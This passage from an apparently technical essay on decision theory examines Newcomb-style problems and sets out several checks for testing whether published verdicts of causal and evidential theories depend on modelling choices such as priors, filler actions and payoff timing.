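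Another proposal calls a problem fair if the results depend only on the agent's policy. By definition, no policy can then do better than the ex ante optimal one. But the rule "follow the ex ante optimal policy" still faces a problem of Skalse's kind. If its model puts $2,000 in the opaque box, the rule recommends that box, so the box should be empty. If its model has the opaque box empty, the rule recommends the other one, so the opaque box should hold $2,000. The guarantee covers agents that already have a correct model, and here the rule has no correct model to use.

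A problem can also be ill-defined for some policies. Everitt and colleagues include a policy they call the paradox-lover, which looks into the opaque box and one-boxes only if it is empty. If the predictor is forecasting the final choice, she is always wrong about this agent, so her error rate cannot be 1%. The model still gives the policy a value of $500,500. MacDermott and colleagues recommend letting accurate predictions depend on the decision rule rather than the decision. A predictor can then forecast, for any policy, what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

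### Checking a published comparison

Five changes to a model help show what a verdict depends on. The first is to write down the scoring distribution for each policy being compared, then replace it with the alternative. If the winner changes, as it does in the five problems here, the result reflects the scorer's assumption about whether hidden states vary with the policy. That assumption needs its own justification, such as an account of how the predictor works.

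The next test is to delay a payoff by one step without changing what causes it. SCDT then one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because, by the time the money arrives, it treats the choice as evidence. If the delay changes a theory's verdict, the change is due to how the value function handles past actions, and should not count for or against causal reasoning in general.

Filler actions are the easiest thing to vary. In the sequential toxoplasmosis problem, raising the probability of the planned filler action from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the SPEDT agent go to the doctor. The story is the same, so the published entry reflects how the model represents a plan rather than a judgement about kittens or doctors.

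Moving uncertainty out of the hidden state needs more care, because merging the hidden states makes SCDT's choices the same as SAEDT's, while leaving both evidential theories unchanged. If SCDT's verdict changes, the result depends on a causal claim that the probabilities of histories don't contain. The change isn't necessarily a mistake, but the modeller should say what would happen if an experimenter assigned the actions at random.

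The last check is to vary the agent's prior over its own actions. In the published toxoplasmosis model, infected agents pet 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%, but an evidential agent always refuses. If the prior is changed to reflect this, with a 1% chance of petting by accident whether or not the agent is infected, petting is no longer a sign of infection. Petting is then worth −4 and refusing −5, so the agent that expected to refuse now pets. If the parasite instead causes most of the accidents, with a chance of 1.6% for infected agents and 0.4% for healthy ones, petting is worth −7, as in the published model, and refusing about −4.97, so the agent refuses. The evidential verdict therefore depends on why the agent might depart from its policy, which is not specified in the story.

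A causal theory's verdict can also depend on this prior. If the price of the contract in Newcomb's problem rises to $600,000, an SCDT agent with an even prior values signing at $400,000 and refusing at $501,000, so it refuses. But an agent that expects to two-box 99% of the time without a contract, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, should assign probability 0.0198 to the box being full. Refusing is then worth $20,800, so an SCDT agent with this prior signs.
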